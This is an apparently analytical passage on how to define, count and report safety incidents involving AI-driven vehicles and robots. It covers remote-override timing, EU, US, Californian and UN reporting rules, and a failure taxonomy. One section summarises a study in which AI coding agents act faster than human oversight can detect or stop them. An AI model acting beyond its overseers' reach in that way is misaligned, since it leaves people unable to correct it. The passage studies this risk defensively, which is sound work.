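A faster radio link would not let the remote operator stop the vehicle in time. Braking takes 22.5 of the 40 metres, which leaves 17.5 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for everything else. The operator needs 1.5 seconds just to notice the hazard and decide. Video delay leaves even less time. If the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the operator sees the hazard 4.5 metres later than a driver on board would.

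Either of two changes would work. At 11.5 m/s, the shuttle could stop in just under 40 metres with the same delays. Alternatively, an automatic brake with a 0.4-second delay could stop it from 15 m/s in 28.5 metres, leaving the operator to deal with slower problems, such as a closed road.

The 40-metre case is a design defect if the company relies on the remote operator to deal with hazards that can appear at that distance. The defect exists from the first day of service, and one entry covers the whole fleet. If a hazard appears and the operator tries but fails to stop the shuttle in time, that is also an incident, even if there is no collision. If the design leaves such hazards to a suitable automatic brake, the operator's slower stop is not a defect. The safety case should state which hazards depend on the operator, because after a crash the company has a reason to claim that none did.

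### Operations that outrun human intervention

Carlucci and colleagues describe the same problem with AI coding agents. They applied STPA and two related methods to a fictional AI company, based on public documents, whose engineers use these agents. One of the eight hazards they list is that the agents act too fast for the people and monitors overseeing them to detect a problem and intervene. Where the public documents give a delay for human review, it is about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and some agents run for hours or even a day at a time.

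The analysis sets three constraints for this hazard:

- Oversight must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action before the agent outruns it.
- If it cannot, the system must notice the gap and either slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up.
- If losses have already occurred, the system must halt the agent, audit what it did in the gap, repair the damage, and change the design before the agent resumes.

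Slowing the shuttle from 15 to 11.5 m/s applies the second constraint to a vehicle. Holding back output works less well for physical machines. A company can queue new code until someone reviews it, but a moving shuttle has no equivalent.

An override also needs someone with the authority to use it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published documents name an executive who could authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but no role with the power to pause or restrict a model's use. They don't claim that companies lack such a role in practice. They also had no operational data, so the hazards they describe are possibilities derived from modelling, not observed events.

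### What the EU asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

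These duties don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle law, or, since the 2026 amendment, to most machinery. From 2 December 2027, they would cover AI that serves as a safety component in a water or electricity network.

The article mentions a safe state but sets no time limit for reaching it. A provider could install a stop button that works in a demonstration but is too slow for the hazards the operator faces. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to intervene depends on enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. It warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The shuttle's remote operator is in that position whenever a hazard appears 40 metres ahead.

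A provider could show that its oversight is effective by publishing a time budget like the one above, with measured delays for each step. The word "effectively" gives a regulator some basis for requesting one, though the article doesn't explicitly require it.

### Braking without a driver on board

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to the US safety standard for light-vehicle brakes, which currently requires a foot pedal. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell on Mondaq, manufacturers could leave out the pedal in driverless cars that have no manual controls. Onboard systems would have to control the braking, and the brakes could not depend entirely on commands from outside the car. The comment period ended on July 27.

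The proposal would remove a weak point from the override, since a car that can brake by itself doesn't need a radio link to stop. But it would not make a remote operator's stop command any faster. For cars without a pedal, NHTSA would measure stopping distance from the moment the electronic braking command is transmitted, much as it now measures from the moment the driver presses the pedal. In the shuttle example, the test would measure roughly the last 22.5 metres and leave out the 34.5 metres before that, so a car could meet the standard even if a remote operator could not stop it in time.

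Removing the pedal also takes away an override from people in the car. The argument for removing it is that a passenger could press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system. That seems reasonable if passengers have another way to stop the car safely, because a passenger can see a danger without any video or transmission delay.

### Remote operators who took over and crashed

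An override can take effect as intended and still cause harm. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include five collisions in which a remote operator was driving one of its robotaxis. Tesla filed the reports under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises the two earliest cases, and UA.News describes all five.

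| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph | Minor injury |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | Property damage |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | Property damage |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Property damage |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph | Property damage |

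The Houston car had stopped on a dead-end road. According to Tesla's narrative in the federal record, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car entered a grassy slope during remote support and hit a "hidden tree stump" as the operator continued to recover it. The record lists the operator type as remote. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that this was the first of these crashes Tesla coded that way.

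In all five cases the operator took control and the car responded, so none was an override failure. They were unsafe actuations in which a person, rather than the planner, chose the movement. The danger also differed from the shuttle's. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, reports that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Those operators were trying to move a stuck car rather than rushing to prevent a collision.

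*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that Tesla told lawmakers its remote operators may drive a car at under 10 mph to move it out of a compromising position. With the shuttle's delays and brakes, a car would need about 12 metres to stop from 10 mph, though a remote driver whose hands are already on the controls would need less. UA.News reports that Waymo has a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with fixed steering angles, though the company says it has used the tool only in training. From 2 mph, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of about 2 metres. But three of the five Tesla crashes happened at 2 mph or less, so a low speed limit reduces damage more reliably than it prevents contact.

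The record should also show what the operator could see. If the stump was visible on the screen, the operator made a mistake. If it was outside the cameras' view, the company had asked the operator to drive without the information needed to do so safely, and a different operator would probably have hit the stump too. Tesla's word "hidden" does not establish which happened.

The filings make such cases difficult to count. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it did not mark the operator as remote, so who was driving could be learned only from the narrative. Under NHTSA's 2025 order, "engaged" includes even a rejected or aborted attempt to switch the system on during the 30 seconds before a crash. An analyst who assumed that the software was driving whenever it was reported as engaged would blame it for collisions that a person caused.

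We also can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla's remote operators from five crashes, because Tesla does not disclose how often they take over. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. It found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, but this is weak evidence about the skill of Tesla's operators because Waymo's remote staff don't normally drive. Leaving a stuck car where it is can also cause problems, as it did when robotaxis stalled in San Francisco.

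### Override failure or failure to act

Carlucci and colleagues use four questions from Thomas's version of STPA to find the cause of a dangerous event. They ask whether the controller (1) gave a wrong command despite correct information, (2) gave a wrong command because the information was false or late, (3) gave the right command but something prevented the machine from receiving or executing it, or (4) gave the right command, and the machine received it but did not respond as expected. A missing command counts as a wrong one. When the controller is a person, the first case points to the operator, and the second points to a misleading output, stale data or lost monitoring. In the third and fourth cases, the override failed.

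These questions leave one difficulty, which is lateness. If the shuttle hits a cyclist after the operator pressed the stop button, the operator may have been slow or the system may have been. The following test deals with both. An event is an override failure if:

1. A person tried to stop or correct the machine to deal with a danger, by a means provided for that purpose or one that people would reasonably expect to work.
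2. The machine did not carry out the command, carried it out too late, or undid it while the danger remained.
3. If lateness was the only problem, the person acted within the time that a trained and attentive operator needs.

The reference to what people would reasonably expect covers both the pilots who pulled back on the control column and a bystander who presses a large red button that turns out to control only the robot's horn. If someone presses a stop button for convenience and it does nothing, the event fails the first condition because no danger was present. It counts instead as a hidden failure, like the dead protective stop found in a monthly test.

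| What happened | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The operator had a clear view and enough time but was looking at a phone | Operator's failure to act |
| The video froze but looked live, so the operator saw no danger | Misleading output |
| The operator pressed stop promptly and the link lost the command | Override failure |
| The operator pressed stop after 4 seconds, and a prompt command would have worked | Operator's late action |
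| The operator pressed stop promptly, but the shuttle needed 57 metres and had 40 | Override failure, and a design defect if the company relied on the operator |
| The operator took control of a stopped car and drove it into a fence | Unsafe actuation by the operator |

An operator's failure to act, like that of the inattentive supervisor at Tempe, does not excuse the machine's failure. If an operator reacts late and the brakes then fail, the record should include both the late reaction and the brake failure.

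The third condition gives companies an incentive to assume that operators react very quickly. If the official reaction time is 0.5 seconds, almost every failed override will look like human error. The figure should come from measurements of the company's own trained staff during ordinary shifts, including the end of a night shift, and should reflect the number of machines each person watches. Someone watching ten shuttles may take 6 seconds to notice a problem on one of them, and a shuttle at 15 m/s covers 90 metres in that time. If most trained operators would have been just as slow, the fault lies in how the company arranged the work.

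To apply the test, an investigator needs to know when the danger became visible on the operator's screen, when the operator gave the command, and when the machine received it, began to respond, and reached a safe state. The log should also show whether anything later cancelled the command. If the log contains only the time of the collision and the time the vehicle received a stop command, the investigator cannot tell whether the operator or the radio link was slow.

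## What regulators of self-driving vehicles require to be reported

To learn that something happened, regulators set reporting triggers, which are observable facts that oblige someone to file an incident report. The US government's trigger for self-driving vehicles is a crash. California also requires reports of some events that don't involve a crash. A United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 sorts events into classes that governments are already trying to redefine.

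### Crashes under the federal order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the manufacturers and operators that the agency has served with it. It took effect on June 16, 2025, and their duty to report lasts until April 2028. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to stay engaged.

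A crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved without touching anything. For example, when a van hits a lamppost to avoid a swerving robotaxi, the robotaxi was involved if anyone alleges that its driving contributed to the crash. A crash must be reported only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it, so a company can't leave out a crash just because the software handed back control a second before impact.

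| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 calendar days after notice | A death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, a vulnerable road user struck (such as a pedestrian or cyclist), an airbag deployment, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the month after notice | Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | No report |

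A company has notice once it learns of the alleged facts, whether from a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified them. It therefore gains less time from recognising an event late than a grid control centre does under NERC's rule. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The $1,000 damage threshold mainly excludes minor crashes in which another driver hits the automated car. If someone bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, its company doesn't have to report the crash, but it does if the robotaxi rolls into the other car and does the same damage.

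Under the order, any of the seven kinds of failure can be reportable if it leads to a crash, but none has to be reported if there is no crash. When a remote operator drove a Tesla robotaxi into a parked SUV at 0.4 mph, the crash was reportable because the car had struck another vehicle. If a robotaxi passes within a few centimetres of a child at 30 mph without hitting anything, the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA can still investigate events without a crash, but it has to learn about them some other way.

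Outsiders may also find it hard to tell the kinds of incident apart, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The operational design domain field could reveal a policy bypass. The narrative may be the only field that shows who was driving, as in two of Tesla's reports.

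NHTSA has asked for approval to keep collecting these reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory incident reporting "remains essential to the agency's safety mandate".

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode. The California Code of Regulations' former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required reports only of deactivations "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safety required someone to end autonomous mode. The California DMV describes the duty more broadly, as applying to any deactivation. Under the rule, a test driver who took over to park at the end of a shift had nothing to report, but one who took over because a cyclist looked unsteady had to decide whether safety had required it.

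California ended disengagement reports in the rules it approved on April 28, 2026. The California DMV wanted data that reflected faults in the driving system, not operational decisions or "conservative safety practices". Stakeholders had proposed reports of system failures instead, arguing that disengagement reports could be burdensome and produce too many entries about routine events. The DMV's explanation of the change does not name these stakeholders. The department had also held a hearing in San Francisco in June 2025. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the speakers and audience represented vehicle and technology manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies.

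The department's case is strong if people use disengagements to compare companies. Suppose two companies test identical cars over the same 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 50 times, while the other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they do so 5 times. The second company looks safer by this measure, even though its test programme is more dangerous.

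A precautionary takeover by the driver may be the only sign of an error that would have hurt someone if the driver had waited. In Collision Repair's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control*, John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, an early critic, cites the companies' filings as evidence that the cars still needed a human driver. The filings showed that the cars did not always detect pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or low branches. Google's first filing covered 424,331 self-driving miles.

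Simpson's evidence came from the explanations in the reports, which could be useful even if the totals were not. A regulator can learn little about safety from a total of 50 takeovers, but would learn of a specific fault if the explanations showed that 12 takeovers happened at the same kind of junction because the car did not detect cyclists. The department could have stopped using the total and still required the explanations, but its new rules require them only for takeovers caused by a system failure.

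### What California requires instead

The new triggers are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the final rules for test vehicles. All three require monthly reports.

| Event | When a report is due | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over, or brings the car to a safe stop, because of the failure | Companies with a permit to test with a driver |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Companies with a permit to test without a driver |
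| Hard braking | The automated system slows the car by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Companies with either permit |

Reports of system failures and immobilisations are due around the middle of the following month, and braking reports by the 30th. These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect, so they could not have started before late August 2026.

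The rules define a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", or system failure for short, as a "malfunction in an automated driving system and/or other vehicle system". The malfunction must keep the automated system "from reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis", which includes situations in which driving is "degraded or inhibited". A company must report these failures even if its simulations predict that no collision would have followed.

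A company can still argue that a near miss involved no malfunction. Suppose the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had been watching the road and steered around the pedestrian. The software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions, but it was designed to do so and reported no fault. Uber could have said that nothing had malfunctioned, while a regulator could have said that the car's driving was plainly degraded. Both readings are possible, but Uber would have decided first whether to report the near miss. If it had decided not to, the regulator would probably never have heard about it.

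California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) gives companies nine causes of a system failure to choose from, including software, hardware, weather, other road users and loss of communication. The form also covers deployed Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over. It does not cover fully driverless cars. If a fully driverless car malfunctions without stopping, colliding or braking hard, none of those three reporting triggers applies.

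An immobilisation is "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" by a driverless car that can't continue driving. A stop of any length counts, so companies don't have to decide how long a stop must last to be serious. The company must report how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other, as could happen in a stall like the one in San Francisco in December 2025.

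The definition may exclude many of the stops in a stall like that one. If a car waits 15 minutes for a remote employee to confirm that it may cross a dark junction, and then drives on by itself, nobody has driven or retrieved it. Yet the reporting section lists a command from a remote assistant as one way to clear a stuck car, so whether the stop counts is open to dispute.

The braking trigger is much easier to apply because software can check it without human judgment. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second slows by exactly 3 m/s, which is enough to meet the trigger. The rule applies whether the car was avoiding a child or a shadow. The company must then report what the system identified as the reason for braking, and one of the options is "no recognized object". If a company selects that option 30 times in a month, the department has a clear reason to ask about false alarms.

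Failing to brake does not trigger a report, and neither does hard braking on a 25 mph street, where a car is more likely to meet children and cyclists. A company could also report fewer events by limiting its cars' braking to 4.9 m/s². This limit might suit a car that brakes needlessly for shadows, but it would be dangerous in an emergency. A regulator should therefore read the braking reports together with the crash reports.

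California requires companies to send it the full federal collision report by the federal deadline. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California. Companies must also keep for three years the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which would help an investigator establish what the car detected and when it braked.

Companies must report the miles they drive each month and say so if they had no events. The department can therefore calculate rates and distinguish a month without immobilisations from a missing report. According to Inside Global Tech, the new rules don't change robotaxi companies' separate duties to the California Public Utilities Commission.

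### Occurrences under the UN regulation

UN Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to monitor the performance of automated driving systems after deployment and report on it, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The regulation covers these systems in cars, buses, trucks and quadricycles, which are small four-wheeled vehicles. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it at its June 22 to 26, 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

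According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation said in March 2026 that it relies less on fixed tests than on companies' safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service. This makes those reports important, because if a kind of failure does not have to be reported, a regulator may have no test result that reveals it either.

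The regulation calls the events that manufacturers must report "occurrences". Draft guidance from May 2026 includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, but by October governments were asking for changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom said that the definition of "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent, that some units were undefined, and that the templates classified damage in conflicting ways.

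Another British concern is whether a threshold based on delta-V, a vehicle's change in velocity in a collision, works for quadricycles. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one has the larger delta-V. If a 500 kg quadricycle and a 1,500 kg car collide, the quadricycle's delta-V is three times the car's, so under a single threshold the crash could be critical for the quadricycle's manufacturer but not for the car's. The European Commission has proposed delta-V thresholds for every category of vehicle, along with objective, measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence.

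A delta-V threshold can apply only to collisions, so whether a manufacturer must report a stalled car or a lost video link depends on how the other classes are worded. Until governments settle those definitions, two manufacturers could reasonably classify the same stall differently.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform on the road, but leaves regulations to set out the details of what companies must report. Those regulations will also need workable definitions.

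### Which failures reach the regulator

The US federal order can cover all seven kinds of failure after a crash. The table shows what California's rules for test vehicles add and what neither covers. Other duties, such as recalling defective vehicles, may still apply.

| Kind of failure | Captured in California without a crash | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading output | Nothing specific | A remote operator takes a frozen picture for live video, and a cyclist happens to stay clear |
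| Unsafe actuation | Hard braking on faster roads | A driverless car does not brake for a pedestrian, who jumps back |
| Stale-state operation | A malfunction that makes a test driver take over | A driverless car drives on for a second with a frozen camera and hits nothing |
| Loss of observability | Lost communication that degrades the driving and makes a test driver take over | A driverless car keeps driving for a minute while its remote staff see a black screen |
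| Failed mitigation | A protective stop that leaves a driverless car stuck in a travel lane | A depot test finds that the emergency braking does not work |
| Policy bypass | A traffic violation for which a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance | A car enters a closed street and no officer sees it |
| Override failure | Nothing specific | A remote stop command arrives too late, but the pedestrian has moved away |

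The new reporting triggers omit override failure, which is a serious gap because the stop command may be the last protection left. Before testing without a driver in California, a company must state in its safety case the average and maximum communication delays between the car and its remote assistants, and explain how it tested that operations remain safe despite them. But if a stop command later takes four seconds and nobody is hurt, none of the new triggers requires the company to report it.

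### Facts, causes and near misses

Reporting requirements are easiest to enforce when the events that trigger them leave evidence outside the company, as injuries do. A towing firm keeps an invoice, and drivers stuck behind a robotaxi can film it. A company that hides such an event runs a considerable risk of being caught. Hard braking usually leaves evidence only in the company's own data, but an auditor with access to that data could check every report against it.

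Even when reporting triggers are factual, they depend on companies classifying their systems correctly. According to NHTSA, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, under earlier versions of the federal order. This error matters more under the current order because a crash that only requires a tow-away must be reported within five days if it involves an automated driving system, but doesn't have to be reported if it involves a Level 2 system. NHTSA can correct a mislabeled report, but it may never receive one if a company wrongly classifies an automated driving system as Level 2.

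Causes are harder to check, and new designs may add to the difficulty. Some cars now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from perception to decision. In a paper for the October talks, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that it is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the root cause of an accident. A company that uses one may be unable to tell whether a strange manoeuvre was a malfunction, and therefore whether California's system-failure rule requires a report.

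The European Commission hopes to make near misses measurable. It tested two indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance was better at separating crashes from normal driving. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance indicator rated the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time.

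That is a good result for research, but an indicator with that score would make a poor reporting trigger by itself. It might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal driving, or 2,000 of every 10,000 normal stretches. Because crashes are rare, most of its flags would be false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false reports but miss more of the dangerous events. The Commission presents such indicators as support for safety cases and monitoring, which seems a better use for them, since an engineer can look for a rising trend without reporting every flag.

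California's braking rule is a more practical model than the system-failure rule. The measured braking rate determines whether a company must file, and the company explains the cause afterwards. If the explanation is wrong, the regulator still has the date, place and braking rate, and can ask for the sensor data. Under the system-failure rule, whether a company must file depends on its explanation, so if it misjudges the cause, the regulator may have no report to check.

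## Writing a definition that different people apply alike

A regulator can require a report whenever a clear-cut event such as hard braking occurs. A company's own incident log also has to include failures that cause no such event, like a stop command that arrives late but hurts nobody. Deciding which of these failures count takes judgement, and two people may judge the same one differently.

The following working definition combines the tests for the seven kinds of failure. Its wording does not come from any law or standard.

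> A safety incident is an event in which an AI-driven physical system helped cause harm, or in which one of the seven kinds of failure removed a safety barrier while harm was credible.

A safety barrier is anything that the design, the risk assessment or the law relies on for safety, such as a speed limit, a brake, or a supervisor who has an accurate view of the situation and a working stop button. Harm is credible if someone or something could realistically have been in the way.

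### One robot, four labels

Suppose a warehouse closes an aisle to robots at 10:05 so that a worker can repair a rack. The robots' map feed stopped at 10:00, so their maps don't show the closure. At 10:12 a robot enters the aisle. The supervisor's screen uses the same old map and shows the aisle as clear. A colleague shouts a warning over the radio and the supervisor presses stop at once, but the command arrives three seconds late. By then the proximity sensor in the bumper has halted the robot 0.3 metres from the worker.

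Four of the seven failures occurred:

- **Stale-state operation:** the robot acted on a map that was older than the closure.
- **Policy bypass:** it entered an aisle that was closed to protect a worker.
- **Misleading output:** the screen showed the aisle clear, so the supervisor let the robot carry on.
- **Override failure:** the supervisor reacted promptly, but the command took effect too late.

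The bumper does not add a label, because it is a mitigation that worked.

| Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only harm | 0 |
| Count near misses | 1 |
| Working definition | 1 event with four labels |
| Count every label | 4 |

The event should be counted once, because a count of zero would leave it out and a count of four would exaggerate it. Counting labels would also give careless investigators lower totals, since one who never asks about the screen will find only three labels. The robot's movement towards a person should be labelled unsafe actuation only if the robot would have moved dangerously with a current map too, because stale-state operation already covers a wrong movement based on old data. If the log later shows that the planner detected the worker and did not brake, the record gets a fifth label but still counts as one event.

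The near-miss rule gives the same count here, but not in every case. A protective stop that fails a monthly test is not a near miss, but it is a safety incident if people worked near the machine without other protection. A car that swerves to avoid a child who ran into the road has had a near miss, but the event belongs only in the near-miss log because none of the seven failures occurred.

### What the definition has to specify

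Most of the room for disagreement lies in the details, so a company needs a rule for each of them.

| Element | Rule | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Include everything the machine relies on to run safely, such as networks, suppliers' data and remote staff | The map feed is inside, even if another company runs it |
| Operating phase | Count events in service, and events in tests that exposed anyone or anything the test plan did not protect | The robot was in service |
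| Failure | At least one of the seven tests holds | Four hold |
| Exposure | Someone or something could realistically have been within reach while the barrier was missing | A worker was in the aisle |
| Evidence | The failure is more likely than not, and each label says whether it is known or potential | Logs establish three labels, and the fourth depends on the supervisor's memory |
| Start and end | Start when a barrier is missing and harm is credible, and end when the barrier is back or the machines are safely stopped | 10:05 to 10:40 |
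| Exclusions | Leave out administrative breaches, failures that a protected test provoked, and faults in a part whose duplicate still worked | None applies |

Under the rule on operating phase, Uber's fatal crash in Tempe counts as an incident even though the car was a test vehicle, because the pedestrian was not part of the test. A robot dropping a plate in a simulation does not count.

The exclusion for duplicates is easy to abuse. A second stop circuit for the same area is a duplicate, but the bumper does not duplicate the aisle closure, because it acts only once a robot has come close to a worker, whereas the closure should have kept the robot out of the aisle.

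The evidence rule borrows from the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a classification scheme that marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential" and keeps the supporting text and the annotator's reasoning, so editors can upgrade or downgrade the finding later. It also points out that some facts are lost for good, for instance when nobody kept the logs, so even a mandatory reporting system will have gaps. In the warehouse, nobody recorded the supervisor's screen, so the misleading output is "potential" until someone confirms that the screen used the old map.

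Start and end times need definitions of their own. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents requests a start date, an end date and a date of detection but, as Sidhu and colleagues note, does not formally define them. The "end date" could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. In the warehouse, the robot stopped at 10:12, but any other robot could have driven into the same aisle until the feed came back at 10:40. The incident therefore lasted 35 minutes and went undetected for the first seven.

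### How far raters agree

Researchers test a definition by asking several people to classify the same events separately. The percentage of events on which they agree can be misleading when incidents are rare. Suppose two engineers review 100 events and each flags 4 as incidents, but only 1 event is on both lists. They agree on 94 events, mostly because neither flagged them, yet they share only 1 of the 7 events that either flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, which here is 0.04² + 0.96², or about 0.923:

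κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The most useful evidence on driving is *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving* (Prohn and Herbig, 2023), in which three people watched 62 minutes of ambulance video and marked potentially critical situations. Only 54.4% of the situations were marked by all three, often because one person coded a long overtaking manoeuvre as a single event and another split it into several. When all three marked a situation, they mostly agreed on its type, with a kappa of 0.785.

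Prohn and Herbig then added instructions on when a new incident starts. In the final study, two raters agreed on 88.2% of the situations. This overstates the improvement, because two people agree more easily than three and one of the two had trained on videos that others had already coded. Differences over length alone still explained 16 of the 29 situations that only one rater marked. A company that wants comparable counts should therefore define when an event begins and ends before it refines its categories.

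Labels for the kind of failure can also be unreliable. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, checked agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement on how the systems failed was below the conventional threshold of 0.80, so the study treats findings based on those codes as provisional. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders applied a classification of AI security incidents to five cases and scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an agreement index. These results are another reason to count events rather than labels.

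Testing written rules on real incidents and then revising them seems to help people apply them alike. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 failures of cloud services that run AI models. Two raters labelled about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. In a later check on 31 incidents, the kappa for agreement between raters was 0.89. However, the scheme had only four categories of cause, and software failures may be easier to classify than events on a warehouse floor.

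*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between two raters (a kappa of 1.00) on 20 AI failures, but one of the raters was the author who had invented the categories. With so few cases, perfect agreement is also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

A company could run a similar trial before it adopts a definition. It might write up 30 short cases, including several borderline ones, and ask an engineer, a floor supervisor and an outsider to classify them separately. If their answers differ, it should rewrite the definition and test it on new cases, since people remember the ones they have argued about.

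### Severity as a separate record

A label such as "override failure" does not show how serious an event was. A late stop command may delay a robot in an empty aisle or kill someone. The record therefore needs three more entries: the actual harm, the worst harm that could credibly have happened, and the number of barriers left between the failure and that worst harm.

The warehouse robot caused no actual harm. If it weighs 400 kg, the credible worst harm might be a crushed leg, and the bumper was the only barrier left. Suppose another robot backs into a shelf in an empty aisle and breaks a $50 lamp. That robot did more actual harm, but the first event deserves far more attention.

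People are likely to disagree when they rate all of this on one scale. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals rated the harm in nine scenarios on seven levels, from a near miss to an event that may have contributed to a death. Their agreement was low, with an overall kappa of 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 chose moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 the highest level. They agreed more about surgery on the wrong part of the body, which 203 put at the highest level.

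Lee and colleagues suggest that the nurses lacked training in assessing harm, although 283 of them had received some patient-safety training. The scale may be part of the problem. A mislabelled specimen might have no consequences or might lead to the wrong treatment, so some nurses may have rated the harm that occurred and others the harm that could have occurred.

Separate entries remove that ambiguity, but people can still disagree about the credible worst harm. A company can settle much of this in advance by assigning a harm value to each combination of machine type, speed and area. Whoever files the report then looks up "400 kg robot, walking speed, people on foot" instead of imagining an injury. The count of remaining barriers should include only those that were working and independent of the failure. A bumper that nobody had tested for a year probably shouldn't count as a full barrier.

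*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how far actual and possible harm can diverge. In one case, a platform for AI agents had an exposed database. The case scored 2 to 3 on a five-level scale for the harm that occurred, but 4 to 5 for the harm that could have occurred if someone had exploited the database.

### Repeated and fleet-wide failures

The example so far involves only one robot entering a closed aisle. Suppose the same feed serves 40 robots, and six of them enter closed aisles during the outage. A worker is in one of those aisles. A company could report anything from one incident to 40. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

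The AI Incident Database has proposed the term "incident variant" for an event with the same causes, kind of harm and AI system as a known incident. Grouping such events saves work, but individual events can be lost. Paeth and colleagues describe reports on self-driving vehicle crashes that lump many accidents together with no technical details to tell them apart.

The record of a shared failure should list one incident, the number of machines affected, and the number of times a machine put someone or something at risk. In the warehouse, that is 1 incident, 40 robots and at least 1 exposure. The other five entries count as exposures only if somebody could realistically have been in those aisles. Any collision or injury should keep its own record, linked to the shared cause, because each has its own victim, time and place. Linking records is also safer than merging them, because investigators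 often find a common cause late and sometimes find they were wrong about it.

If the feed stops again after the company has declared it repaired, that is a new incident. Otherwise a company could leave a fault in place for a year and report it once. If a fault stays unrepaired, its duration and the growing number of exposures should show how serious it has become.

### When to escalate

Only some incidents need the attention of senior managers or a regulator. Gomez and colleagues built an escalation procedure with eight criteria and tried it on ten AI incidents to see which would call for international coordination. Five did, two called for an alert, and three called for no international response. None of the ten involved a robot or a vehicle. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently.

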